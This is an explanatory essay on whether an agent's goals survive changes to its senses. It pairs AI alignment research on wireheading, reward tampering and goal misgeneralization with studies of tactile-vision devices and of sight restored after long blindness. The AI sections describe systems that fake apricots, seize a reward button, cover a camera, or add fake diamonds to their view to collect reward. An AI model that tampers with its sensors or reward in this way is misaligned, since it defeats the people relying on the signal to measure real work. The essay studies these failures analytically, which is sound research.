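# What happens to an agent's goals when its senses are changed: evidence from people and from AI systems

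## Goals about the world and goals about sensor readings

In psychology and AI research, an agent is broadly anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and acts on them to achieve something, such as a person, a rat, a warehouse robot or a program that books flights. The signals arrive through sensory channels, such as an eye, a patch of skin, a camera or a GPS receiver. These channels can change. People go blind or deaf, surgeons implant devices that feed sound to the nerves, engineers swap one camera for another, and a capable enough AI system may be able to interfere with its own inputs. After such a change, an agent may or may not keep pursuing the same goals. People's goals are usually assumed to carry over, so that a father who loses his sight still wants his children to be well. This assumption is reasonable, but researchers have seldom tested it, because they have mostly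 measured what people can do with a changed sense rather than what they want.

An agent has to infer facts about the world from what it senses, as the brain infers how far away a chair is from the light that reaches the eye. A fact that an agent must infer because it can't observe it directly is a hidden variable (or latent variable), and the agent's internal picture of what is out there and how it changes is its world model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses Neptune as an example. The planet was a hidden variable for astronomers until September 1846. They had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly seen it. Then Johann Galle saw it through a good telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree.

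An agent can have a good goal but a wrong model of the world. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a pizza delivery drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone has goals and beliefs in the minimal sense that Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues adopt in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, whether or not it feels anything. In that sense, a system has beliefs if it can make predictions about some rich domain, and it has goals if it optimizes some objective.

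### An apricot on a plate

In *Environmental goals*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, gives a simple example of how a goal can lose its connection to the world. Someone wants an AI system to put one apricot on a plate. The system has a video camera pointed at the room. A human observer also watches, and presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. Each press sends the system a reward signal, the quantity that trains or drives an agent, through a reward channel, which measures and delivers the signal.

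As long as the button is pressed exactly when there is an apricot on the plate, learning to get the signal is the same as learning to supply the apricot. But Arbital lists four ways the system might get the signal without supplying an apricot. It might make easily made fakes that fool the observer, gain control of the button, change how the button relates to the signal it receives, or take over the reward channel outright. Each method intervenes at a later point between the plate and the signal than the one before it.

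The success of a world goal, such as getting an apricot onto a plate, depends on the state of the world, whatever the sensors show. The success of a sensor goal, such as making a camera show an apricot or making the reward signal equal 1, depends only on what a sensory channel delivers. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent raises its reward signal by changing how the signal is measured or delivered instead of achieving what the signal should track. The word goes back to electrodes in animals' brains.

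Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. All goals in this theory are sensor goals, including those of animals, so sensor goals shouldn't be treated as a defect found only in badly built machines. If nearly all of an animal's distribution lies on feeling a body temperature of 37°C, a chill is an improbable observation, and the animal acts to get warm again. A temperature sense stuck at 37°C would match this distribution as well as a warm body would, but the theory's formula also favors informative observations, which a stuck sense doesn't supply.

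A goal can be about the world and still be the wrong one. The essay *Reward button alignment* considers an AI system that sees, over a video feed, a person pressing a button just before each reward arrives. It argues that the system would come to want the button pressed, much as someone who has had a few doses of an addictive drug wants another. A button press is a real event, so if that is truly the goal, a doctored video feed will not satisfy it. But the goal is still wrong because it leaves out the task the reward was meant to encourage.

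### The same picture in symbols

AI researchers usually write this situation down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The standard form, as in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has a hidden state s, an action a, and an observation o. The agent's sensors enter as a probability distribution,

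O(o | s, a),

which is the chance of receiving observation o when action a has brought the world to state s. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, set two rewards side by side in this model. The intended reward R*(s) depends on the true state. The implemented reward R̃(o) depends on the observation alone. In Yudkowsky's example s includes whether there is an apricot on the plate, and o is the camera image together with the signal from the button. R*(s) is 1 if the apricot is there. R̃(o) is 1 if the signal arrives.

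Since the agent never sees s, pursuing a world goal means acting on a belief, a probability for each possible state. The agent first works out what its last action probably did to the world, and then weighs each state by how well that state predicts the new observation:

belief in s after seeing o ∝ O(o | s, a) × belief in s beforehand

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose it starts with even odds that there is an apricot on the plate, and the camera shows one 95 times in 100 when it is there and 5 times in 100 when it is not. An image of an apricot then raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.95. If someone tapes a photograph of an apricot over the lens, the camera shows an apricot whether or not one is on the plate, so an agent that knows about the tape stays at 0.5. That agent is certain to meet a goal of having the camera show an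 apricot, but has only a 0.5 chance of meeting a goal of having an apricot on the plate.

Replacing a sensor changes O but not s or R*. If a kitchen scale under the plate replaces the camera, the observation becomes a number of grams. The agent's beliefs will be poor until it learns the new O, but "an apricot on the plate" still means what it meant before. A goal defined on camera images assigns no value to a reading in grams, so somebody has to write a new goal. A change of senses can therefore reveal which kind of goal an agent had.

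Tampering is an action that changes O directly. Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only through the state, so that O(o | s, a) = O(o | s). Carrying an apricot to the plate is task-focused, unlike taping up the photograph. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the sensor an adjustable setting, Θ, and write the observation as O(S; Θ). Some changes to Θ are ordinary, such as turning one's head, which changes what the eyes receive from the same room. A change is tampering when the agent pushes Θ outside its intended range, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

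A person using this notation has to decide what the intended range is and what to include in s. If s described everything in the room, including the photograph in front of the lens, the camera would be showing exactly what was in front of it and O would not have changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the link between observations and the features of the world that matter to the task.

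### Four ways to rebuild perception

An agent may lose a channel of information when a sensor's readings stop depending on what the sensor is meant to measure. Friedl and colleagues describe a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, until the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" in a gale. A capable program will stop repeating that reading if it learns of the fault and someone checks its answers against a different station. It will instead estimate the wind from how windy the place usually is, or from the rain and temperature.

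A channel may be replaced, as when a device turns camera images into patterns of touch on the skin. The facts about the room are the same, but the agent receives them as a different kind of observation and has to learn a new O. A channel may also be added, as with Galle's telescope. The agent then keeps its old observations and may now see what it once had to infer.

Finally, the agent may alter a channel itself. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Certain tiles let it add a fake diamond to its view, which moves with it like a picture stuck on a camera lens. It collects the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Such an alteration is behaviour, so it is also evidence about the agent's goal. The fake diamonds make what the agent sees depend less on the world, whereas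 someone who buys glasses makes what they see depend on it more closely.

Whichever of these happens, there are four things to ask:

1. Did the information get through?
2. Did the world model hold?
3. Did the goal hold?
4. Did the feeling of reward follow, or in a machine the reward signal?

Questions about an agent's information, model, goal and reward are separate, and answering one does not settle the others. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its LiDAR readings, which are distances measured by laser, to a human operator. The operator receives every point the drone does but cannot interpret them, and so has the drone's information without its model. The pizza drone had a sound goal but a bad model. Reward is a separate question because an agent need not pursue whatever rewards it. Levine points out that a system trained to maximize a reward often does not seek that reward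 once it is in use, especially when conditions differ from those in training.

### What would show that a goal survived

The easiest evidence to find about an agent's goal is that it does the task well both before and after its senses change, but this evidence is weak. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an AI agent learned to play a game in which a coin was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the end required the same moves. When the researchers moved the coin, without changing the agent's senses, the agent still ran the levels competently and went to the end, but it often skipped the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the case to explain how a system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training.

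Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world model with a goal, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. In Arbital's apricot example, limits on the system's actions during training mean it can get the reward signal only by producing apricots. A system whose goal is apricots therefore acts the same as one whose goal is the signal. They act differently once the limits are removed and an easier way to get the signal becomes available. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for systems that answer questions: no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a system that reports its beliefs honestly rather than giving the answers its evaluators would accept, even if all the feedback is correct.

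Competence alone doesn't show that an agent's goal survived a change to its senses. The agent should also pursue the same outcome through the new sensory channel, prefer that outcome to a mere sign of it, and still value the outcome after achieving it.

The best way to test what an agent is pursuing is to give it a choice. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to walk to a coloured shape in a maze, some on one object and most on two in succession. An agent that reliably reaches a red cross might be pursuing red objects or crosses. The researchers put each agent in mazes containing two objects, ran each of 276 pairs 100 times, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting. Shape usually affected the choice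 more than colour did, and agents retrained on a second object kept some of their attraction to features of the first.

To separate an outcome from its sign, Taylor and colleagues compare two rooms. One contains a sandwich, and the other has a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, a rock that weighs the same as a sandwich on the scale, and a human whom the system has tricked into pressing the button. The sensor readings in the two rooms match at first, but moving the camera would show that the picture is paper. An agent with a goal about the world has a reason to care about that difference, and a fair test lets it find out and then choose. Some systems respond poorly to signs of a goal even when nothing is hidden. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model moving through a grid world always succeeded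 when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. But goal-like objects that had no use still influenced it, perhaps because keys often mean progress in the games described in its training data.

The test of value comes from animal psychology. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets repellent by pairing them, away from the lever, with an injection that causes sickness. The rats are later returned to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets. Some press less, which shows they had been pressing for the food. Others, often after long training, press as much as before, even though they would refuse the pellets. Their pressing is a habit, meaning that they keep the skill but the outcome no longer matters. *Goal-directed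 actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a gentler way to devalue the reward, giving the mice 45 minutes of access to the flavoured drink they have been working for. The amount of practice does not reliably predict whether a habit forms. Bouton reports that rats were still working for the food after more than a thousand rewarded presses in a set-up where the cue for pressing led to food only half the time, while about 360 were enough to produce a habit in other set-ups.

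This test can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) had 107 students press keys for money, then told them that one of the outcomes now meant a loss. Thirty-six changed their pressing relatively little, which looks like habit. But they also rated the losing outcome as more pleasant than the other students did, and some had probably misunderstood the instructions and still thought the outcome was worth working for. Similarly, when a person's sense has been changed, it is easy to conclude that they have lost interest in something when they may only be unable to make it out yet with the changed sense.

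## Tactile vision for blind people

In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita, a rehabilitation specialist, and his colleagues began building devices that turned television camera images into patterns of touch, so that blind people could feel what was in front of the camera. Researchers call this use of a device to deliver one sense's information through another "sensory substitution". A white cane does something similar. In *Seeing with the Brain*, Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek (2003) point out that a blind person using a cane perceives a kerb or a puddle without being aware of any sensation in the hand holding the cane.

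Researchers studying these devices wrote only a few sentences about what users wanted or enjoyed. Those sentences describe blind people who recognised a partner's face through the device and were disappointed that they felt so little emotion.

### What users learned to do

*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) described a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, arranged in a square about ten inches across. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the camera image was bright and stayed still when it was dark, so the picture had no greys. The person in the chair could zoom the camera and aim it by turning two wheels on its tripod.

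People could follow a moving stripe almost as soon as they sat down, but they took longer to recognise objects. Seven people, all blind from birth, each spent more than 40 hours in the chair and practised on about 25 things, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. They often needed up to 15 minutes to recognise a new object. By its fifth appearance they could often name it within 10 seconds, and they learned later objects faster than earlier ones. They could also describe how several objects stood on a table, even when one partly hid another, partly because things farther back appear higher in the picture. One experienced user, a psychologist, had spent years teaching students how an object's apparent size depends on its distance, but he only really understood it when he felt an image grow on his back as an object came closer to the camera.

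Later versions had between 100 and 1,032 points and pressed against the back, the abdomen or the thigh. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues report that users recognised faces, and that they could bat a ball rolling off the edge of a table with over 95% accuracy, though they don't say how many people or attempts the figure covers. One blind worker inspected and assembled parts on an electronics production line, leaning his abdomen against a 100-point array clipped to the workbench. All this was slow compared with sight. Bach-y-Rita told the science writer Zimmer (1993) that recognising a face could take a minute in an uncluttered laboratory with as much contrast as possible.

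The group later moved to the tongue, which is sensitive, always wet and needs only about 3% of the voltage that a fingertip does. Their display was a 12 × 12 grid of electrodes. In 2001 Sampaio and colleagues used a grid of this kind for an eye test in which people say which way a letter E is facing. *How well do you see what you hear?* (Haigh, Brown and colleagues, 2013) reports that all the participants managed an acuity of 20/860, meaning they could read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 860. Two of them reached 20/430 after nine hours of training. The threshold for legal blindness in the United States is 20/200.

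Even these figures are probably too good. The camera took in a view 54° wide and the grid was 12 points across, so each point covered 4.5°. An E needs at least two points, or 9°, which is 540 minutes of arc. Normal sight can read a letter that spans 5 minutes of arc. The best acuity the grid should allow is therefore

20 / (20 × 540 ÷ 5) = 20/2160,

and Haigh and colleagues conclude that the users' real acuity may have been far lower than reported. Another team got scores between 20/1800 and 20/8400 from a 10 × 10 tongue grid. In that experiment Chebat, Rainville and colleagues (2007), in *Tactile-'visual' acuity of the tongue in early blind individuals*, found no significant overall difference between 15 people who had been blind from early in life and 24 sighted people, although more of the blind participants were among the top scorers.

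### How a buzz on the back becomes an object in the room

With practice, many users began to describe objects instead of vibrations. The group's 1969 paper in *Nature*, quoted in *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*, reports that the information "seems to come from in front of the camera". Experiencing a signal as coming from an object in the world, rather than from the skin that receives it, is called distal attribution. It matters for a person's goals because someone who notices only a buzz can want the buzz to change but can't use it to reach for a cup.

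People recognized shapes much better when they could move the camera themselves. White and colleagues asked people to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, people were close to guessing even after 60 attempts. When the experimenters corrected their mistakes, they reached 60% after 54 attempts. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right by the third block of 18 attempts. They described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it. Some users ducked when a flick of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image.

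Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, explains this as the brain working out the most probable cause of a signal. A pattern felt on the back is usually caused by something touching it, and while the camera stays fixed, the brain has no evidence of another cause. When the user pans the camera to the right, the pattern slides to the left, and it returns when she pans back. Objects pressed against someone's back don't behave like this, so a cause at a distance becomes more likely. She can also feel from her muscles and joints which way she has turned the camera, and by combining that direction with the position and size of the pattern, she can work out where the object is.

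The reasoning has the same form as the apricot example:

odds of a distant object after a pan = odds before × P(shift | distant object) ÷ P(shift | something touching the back)

Here P(shift | ...) is the probability that the pattern moves to match the camera's pan, given that cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a distant object start at 1 to 99, and that a matching shift has a probability of 0.95 if there is a distant object and 0.1 if something is touching the back. Each matching shift then multiplies the odds by 9.5, so after three they are nearly 9 to 1 in favour of a distant object. With a fixed camera there are no such shifts, so the odds stay at 1 to 99.

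Researchers disagree about what the user's movement contributes. White and colleagues suggested that a signal that changes in step with the user's movements is necessary and sufficient for experiencing an outside world. The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë argue that users have to learn the regular ways the signal changes as they move. Briscoe thinks movement helps mainly because it tells the user where the camera is pointing, which she could in principle learn in some other way. He cites experiments with prism glasses that shift the view sideways. People adapt to them faster if they move, but they can adapt while sitting still if the mismatch between what they see and what they feel is obvious enough. That favours Briscoe's account, although adjusting to a shifted view is a smaller change than learning to perceive a room through one's back.

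The evidence for distal attribution is weaker than its fame suggests. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, note that it comes mostly from what users said, and that the most quoted description came from a philosophy student, who was hardly naive. Kilian, Neugebauer and colleagues (2022), in *The Unfolding Space Glove*, tested people wearing a glove that signals nearby obstacles by vibrating on the back of the hand. They found no specific sign of distal attribution after about two hours of wear. But most of Bach-y-Rita's early subjects had 20 to 40 hours of training, and one had 150, so two hours may have been too short.

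### Three weeks of listening to pictures

A later family of devices turns images into sound. The best known, The vOICe, scans each image from left to right every second or two, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points a louder sound. *Seeing 'Where' through the Ears* (Proulx, Stoerig and colleagues, 2008) reports a 21-day experiment with 13 sighted volunteers. Eight used the device only during tests. Three also used it in daily life for at least four hours a day, two of them for all 21 days and one for the last ten. Two never used it. In the tests, everyone wore a blindfold and pressed light buttons until they hit the one that was lit.

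| Use of the device | Presses needed, 18 possible lights, first session | Same task, fourth session | Presses needed, 164 possible lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15 | no improvement | 73.6 |
| Tests only | 8.4 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Tests and daily life | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

People without the device were quicker on the 18-light task because they hit every button they could reach. Three of the volunteers wore a blindfold day and night for all three weeks, but this made little difference to their scores. Daily use seems to have helped a lot, though it's hard to be sure with three people, and Proulx and colleagues can't say whether the everyday setting or just the extra hours made the difference. Because the experimenters chose every target, the study shows that people can find things through a new channel but doesn't show which things they would have looked for if left to themselves.

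Training has produced less even gains with tongue displays. In *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently of visual pathway*, training raised users' average score on a commercial tongue display from 12.3% to 42.6% for locating a light, but only from 13.1% to 16.3% for detecting motion. After equal training with the glove and a cane, Kilian and colleagues' sighted beginners were faster with the cane, crossing an obstacle course in an estimated 31 seconds, compared with 48 with the glove.

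### Recognising a face without the feeling

*Seeing with the Brain*, by Bach-y-Rita and colleagues, reports that experienced blind users of tactile vision devices could perceive faces and printed pictures but were "very disappointed". A *Playboy* centrefold carried no emotional message for them, and the face of a wife or girlfriend was unpleasant because it conveyed no affection. But a blind infant using such a device smiled when he recognised a toy and reached for it, and a blind ten-year-old was enchanted by a flickering candle flame.

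This finding bears most directly on what people want, but it takes up only one paragraph, which omits how many users reacted this way, whether they had ever been able to see, and how their reactions were recorded. *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings*, by Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues, draws on an earlier chapter by Bach-y-Rita and gives the number of men who looked at the nude pictures as two. In that chapter, the infant smiles at his mother's approach, not at a toy. The accounts may describe two separate smiles, or the details of one may have changed in the retelling.

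If the paragraph is right, these users received the information and knew whose face it was, but the feeling was missing. Their goals may well have survived, since they would hardly have been disappointed unless they still wanted to enjoy seeing their partners. But this is a guess from one word. An experimenter could easily have checked it by offering several photographs and noting which ones the users went back to. The infant gives slightly better evidence about goals, because he reached for the toy, which suggests that he wanted the thing itself. It's unclear how far to compare him with the adults, though, because a baby can grab and chew a toy, while an adult can only look at a centrefold.

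### Why the feeling might be missing

The simplest explanation is that the picture was too poor. Suarez and colleagues consider this, citing the acuity figures from the tongue. White and colleagues' findings also support it, since some users could recognise objects by their outlines many hours before they could make out facial features in a photograph. So a man might recognise his wife by the shape of her head and hair but be unable to make out her smile.

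Suarez and colleagues doubt that this is a complete explanation. They imagine a device that visually displays everything the nose would have told people about a rose, which should be feasible because smell carries far less information than sight. They find it plausible that the display still wouldn't give people the pleasure of smelling a rose. This is an intuition, not an experimental result, but people do sometimes recognize something without the feeling that normally accompanies it. People with Capgras syndrome see a close relative's face perfectly well but feel no familiarity, and conclude that the relative is an impostor.

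Bach-y-Rita thought that users needed more practice. He compared them to people who learn a second language as adults and find that its swear words have no force. On this view, the feeling should develop with long use, and most easily in people who start as babies, which fits the smiling infant. Lenay and colleagues, whom Suarez and colleagues quote, put more weight on using the devices with other people. Blind people usually use them alone, and Lenay's group argues that the emotional value of things depends on a shared history among people who perceive them together. The two ideas overlap, since people learn the force of swear words from other speakers. An experiment could distinguish them by giving one group of users hundreds of hours alone and another group the same hours with each other.

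The last possibility is that the pleasure of seeing a face is specific to sight and doesn't transfer. Deroy and Auvray observe that people who perceive a shape through one sense don't automatically get the pleasure or pain they felt when perceiving it through another. But the case of S.B. is evidence against the strong form of this explanation. He lost his sight as a baby and regained it at 52, and he could then recognise facial expressions by sight but was not moved by them. His case suggests that a person's history with a sense matters more than which sense it is. Practice and company are therefore the better explanations, though there is very little evidence to go on.

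### Two ways to add the pleasure

Device users do feel pleasure, but often in the signal itself, regardless of the object it represents. Suarez and colleagues mention that some users of The vOICe find some of its sounds beautiful, and that people enjoy wearing a belt that vibrates on the side facing north. Suarez and colleagues propose using this pleasure by pairing pleasant signals with pleasant objects. They prefer sound for this because patterns of touch vary only in strength and position, so it is hard to make some much more pleasant than others.

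In a fixed pairing, the designers would program the device to recognise things such as a face or a landscape and add a pleasant sound to the usual code. Suarez and colleagues object that this imposes a feeling on the user. Real pleasure in a face or a painting often develops over several encounters, and it changes with mood. The pleasant sound would also reward pointing the camera at anything the software classifies as a landscape, including a poster, and would not play for a real landscape that the software failed to recognise.

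Suarez and colleagues prefer a user-guided pairing, in which the user labels the pictures. A man might look at a picture through the device, notice that he feels nothing, and tell the device that the picture ought to be pleasant. The next time he looks at it, the device adds a sound he likes. This follows his own tastes, but it also gives him control of a reward channel, as if the person in Arbital's example could press the button herself. If he marked every view as pleasant, he would hear pleasant sounds wherever he pointed the camera and could learn nothing from them about what was there. Suarez and colleagues raise a milder worry, that the pleasure might come to seem like his own choice rather than a response to the picture. They also note that the device has to keep its basic code fixed underneath the added sounds, or users may never learn to recognise anything.

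Both remedies are proposals, and Suarez and colleagues leave open whether the pleasure would ever move from the sound to the object. The devaluation test used on rats could show whether it had. For example, a user might learn to enjoy finding lilacs because the device plays a few harp notes when she finds them. Researchers could play her those notes until she is sick of them, then see whether she still looks for lilacs. If she stops, she was looking for lilacs in order to hear the harp.

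Ordinary life may provide the pairing better than either remedy. When a mother comes into view, she usually brings food or comfort, and a baby who perceives her through a device gets those too. He then learns to enjoy her arrival, because there is no added signal to enjoy instead.

### Perceiving or reading?

Deroy and Auvray argue that the field has assumed from the start that using a device is a kind of perceiving, and has interpreted its results to fit. They think it is closer to reading. A child learning to read already understands speech. She learns a code that links marks on a page to spoken words, and with practice the decoding becomes automatic. Reading gives her a second way to get meanings she could already get from speech. In the same way, they argue, a device user learns to link patterns of sound or touch to objects and shapes he already knows through another sense.

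This would explain why users need training, often with explicit instruction, and why they remain slow. Users take about eight hours to become reasonably good with the tongue display. They also identify new objects faster when the objects belong to categories they trained on, which suggests that they use their knowledge of objects as well as the raw pattern. No one has shown that users can follow several objects at once, as sighted people do easily. If Deroy and Auvray are right, better cameras and finer grids won't make using these devices the same as seeing.

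Some results from the early experiments suggest that tactile vision differs from reading. White and colleagues' users ducked when the image on their backs suddenly grew, which people don't do when they read the word "ball". Some sighted people also described a pair of turning rods as moving in depth the first time they felt them, before they could have learned a code. Deroy and Auvray themselves say that the comparison with reading suits sound devices best. The vOICe, a sound device, uses a largely arbitrary code, whereas a circle feels round on a touch array.

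In *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021) trained 16 people on The vOICe for three hours and compared them with 16 who had no training. Everyone had to identify sounds that stood for slanted lines while irrelevant lines appeared on a screen. After training, the lines on the screen affected how well people identified the sounds, so hearing the sounds now involved some of the same processing as seeing. This could count as a reply to the reading objection, but a practised reader would also show automatic interference of this kind. The experiment was in fact modelled on the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour, because they can't help reading the word. Activity in blind users' visual cortex is also inconclusive, since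 that area may be processing touch.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an emerging consensus that the experience is a mixture of several senses, or something new, and can't be reduced to either the sense the device uses or the one it replaces. This matters less for a person's goals than one might expect, since someone who reads that the house is on fire runs out as fast as someone who sees the flames. The reading account also doesn't explain by itself why some users were disappointed, because people cry over novels. But those people have had years of reading practice and have used the language's words with others, so the comparison again suggests that practice and contact with other people matter.

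People with sensory impairments barely use the devices. According to the encyclopedia, this is because the devices are poorly designed and take mental effort to use. The lack of pleasure may be another reason. Suarez and colleagues cite the psychologist Charles Spence, who argued that substitutes for taste and smell would be far less appealing if they didn't give the pleasure of tasty or fragrant things. For example, someone who has lost the sense of smell may have little use for a device that detects garlic in their dinner but doesn't let them enjoy the smell.

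## Sight restored after fifty years of blindness

Blind people who used tactile vision devices received a coarse picture through the skin, so it is hard to tell whether the coarseness or the skin caused their disappointment. Eye surgery can give a blind person sight itself. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) is one of the fullest accounts of such a patient. The two psychologists followed a man known as S.B. from seven weeks after his first operation until he died.

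S.B. lost his sight at about ten months old, apparently from an infection after a smallpox vaccination. He learned boot repairing at a school for the blind in Birmingham and later worked as a boiler scraper. In December 1958, when he was 52, a surgeon grafted a new cornea onto his left eye, and three weeks later another onto his right. Surgery can't help an eye that doesn't respond to light, so he had never been blind in the strict sense. But before the grafts he could tell only where light was coming from with his left eye, and see only hand movements close to his face with his right. Gregory and Wallace found no mention of useful sight in his school records, and his sister remembered bandages covering his eyes for most of his early childhood. He died in August 1960.

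### What touch had taught him

At his first examination, S.B. could name almost any object in the room. He could tell the time from a wall clock, because he had always told it by feeling the hands of a watch with no glass. He could read capital letters, which he had learned by touch from blocks at school, but not lower-case letters, which the school hadn't taught that way.

He did worse with things he couldn't have felt. He was surprised that the moon was a crescent, because he expected a "quarter moon" to look like a quarter of a cake. Buses seemed the right length but too tall, probably because he had often walked along them but never felt their full height. When he drew a bus, he gave it the spoked wheels of a cart and left out the front, which a blind man would have reason to avoid touching. Gregory and Wallace report that he still left out the front in a drawing a year later.

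At the Science Museum in London, Gregory and Wallace showed S.B. a large lathe in a glass case. He could make out only what he thought was a handle, and he became agitated. An attendant opened the case, and S.B. ran his hands over the machine with his eyes shut. Then he stepped back, looked, and said, "Now that I've felt it I can see." He named many of the parts and explained how they would work. His eyes had already been giving him observations, but he didn't know which states of the world produced them. By touching the lathe, he learned its state, so he could then learn what that state looked like.

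S.B. had much more trouble with faces. In hospital he knew people by their voices, and in London he said he recognised them by the colour of their clothes. Six months after the operation he could pick out friends across a pub, but perhaps by their clothes or the way they moved. Gregory and Wallace report that facial expressions meant nothing to him, although he is sometimes described as recognising them without being moved by them. His case is therefore poor evidence on whether feelings carry over from one sense to another.

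### What lasted and what changed

S.B. was interested in machines all his life. A school report from 1918, when he was 12, calls him "greatly interested in machinery". His first drawing was of a cobbler's hammer, a subject he chose himself. In hospital he got up at six to watch the traffic and "collected" types of lorry. Six months after the operation, he proudly showed Gregory and Wallace a circular saw he had just installed in his shed, and ran it with alarming confidence. He also badly wanted to drive but never did, and in *The case of Sidney Bradford*, an interview recorded in 2006, Gregory remembered this as S.B.'s great regret.

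His mood changed much more. When Gregory and Wallace met him in hospital, he was cheerful and sure of himself, but within weeks he was bored and dispirited. When he was blind, he had crossed streets alone in his own town, sometimes walking briskly into parked vehicles. Now traffic frightened him even when someone he trusted was leading him. Six months after the operation he called the world drab, and he sometimes didn't bother to put the light on at night. His workmates teased him because he couldn't read. Gregory and Wallace thought he had lost his self-respect because the things he had been proud of managing as a blind man now seemed paltry to him.

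He did enjoy bright colours, mirrors and the pigeons in Trafalgar Square, and he laughed when two giraffes looked down at him over the top of a cage. He also cheered up at his local pubs.

### Did he want different things?

His wife offered an explanation in a letter of June 1960, which Gregory and Wallace printed. She wrote that "our world is not grand as we thought" and that he hadn't known how people acted until he could see. If she was right, his goals had stayed the same while his model of the world had improved, and he had learned that the world was worse than he had thought.

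Much of the evidence fits this. Gregory and Wallace include a letter in which Gregory suggested that S.B. now felt he was competing with sighted people, and realised he had missed the chance of an interesting, well-paid job because he was blind. Gregory admitted that he had inferred this and that S.B. had never said so. If Gregory was right, S.B. may have wanted respect and a good job as much as before, and been miserable because he had found out how far he was from having them. Leaving the light off fits too, since someone who wanted sight for what it would bring might stop bothering with it where it brought little, though it could equally have been a habit after fifty years of blindness.

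Her explanation works less well for his sense of beauty. Soon after the first operation he told a newspaper that his wife was as bonny as he had expected. Some weeks later he told the journalist Merrick Winn that he had always thought women were lovely, but found them ugly now that he could see them. He could hardly have had a standard for how a lovely woman should look, so sight can't simply have shown him that women fell short of it. More probably he had acquired new likes and dislikes. He also began to notice blemishes in paint and wood. None of this shows that he cared less about his wife.

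Illness makes the decline harder to interpret, because pain and depression can make anyone lose interest in things, even if their sight hasn't changed. By December 1959 he had been off work for six weeks with shingles and nerve pain, and by the following June his hands trembled so badly that he couldn't cut up a sausage. His wife thought that cruel treatment years earlier had also contributed.

S.B.'s trip to London came close to offering him a planned set of choices. Almost all the famous buildings bored him, but the pigeons, a working steam engine and the lathe did not. Winn, who spent ten days with him, concluded that he "could see but did not care", and that he had been looking at things largely to avoid disappointing his hosts. Perhaps he only lacked interest in the things that sighted people thought he should want to see. On balance, his interests seem to have survived, though his tastes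 changed somewhat and he became very unhappy.

### Earlier patients and Virgil

Marius von Senden, who had reviewed 66 published cases of people operated on for early blindness, wrote to S.B.'s surgeon that S.B. was in the same crisis as nearly all of them. A patient described in 1777 complained that everything she saw gave her a disagreeable feeling, and said she would rather be blind again than always feel that way. Georg Beer, who operated around 1800, found that his patients soon became gloomy and avoided the company they had once depended on. He suspected that their pride was hurt, because they suddenly found that they knew less than other people their age about even the most trivial things.

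*To See and Not See* (Sacks, 1993) retells another of von Senden's cases, in which a man threatened to tear his eyes out because being able to see would mean leaving the asylum for the blind and his fiancée there. His goal of staying with her is unusually clear.

Sacks's own patient, whom he calls Virgil, had been blind since he was about six. His fiancée pushed for surgery, his mother opposed it, and Virgil expressed no preference. In September 1991, when he was fifty, a surgeon removed the cataract from his right eye. Virgil had loved animals and baseball while blind, and after the surgery he asked to visit a zoo and looked forward to watching a live game. Like S.B. with the lathe, he could describe a gorilla only after feeling a bronze statue of one. He worked as a massage therapist, and he was slightly disgusted to see blemishes on skin that had felt smooth, so he found it a relief to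 massage with his eyes shut. He was under strain, but seeing his mother and the family farm at Christmas made him very happy.

In February 1992 Virgil caught pneumonia, which led to respiratory failure. He lost his job, his house and nearly all his sight. Sacks ends by calling this second blindness a gift that released Virgil from a struggle he couldn't win. That assumes a lot about Virgil's feelings, since Sacks also describes him raging at his helplessness and at the loss of what he had been promised. Sacks suspects that low blood oxygen had been disrupting Virgil's sight almost since the operation. If so, some of his trouble seeing came from his lungs and not from having to learn a new sense.

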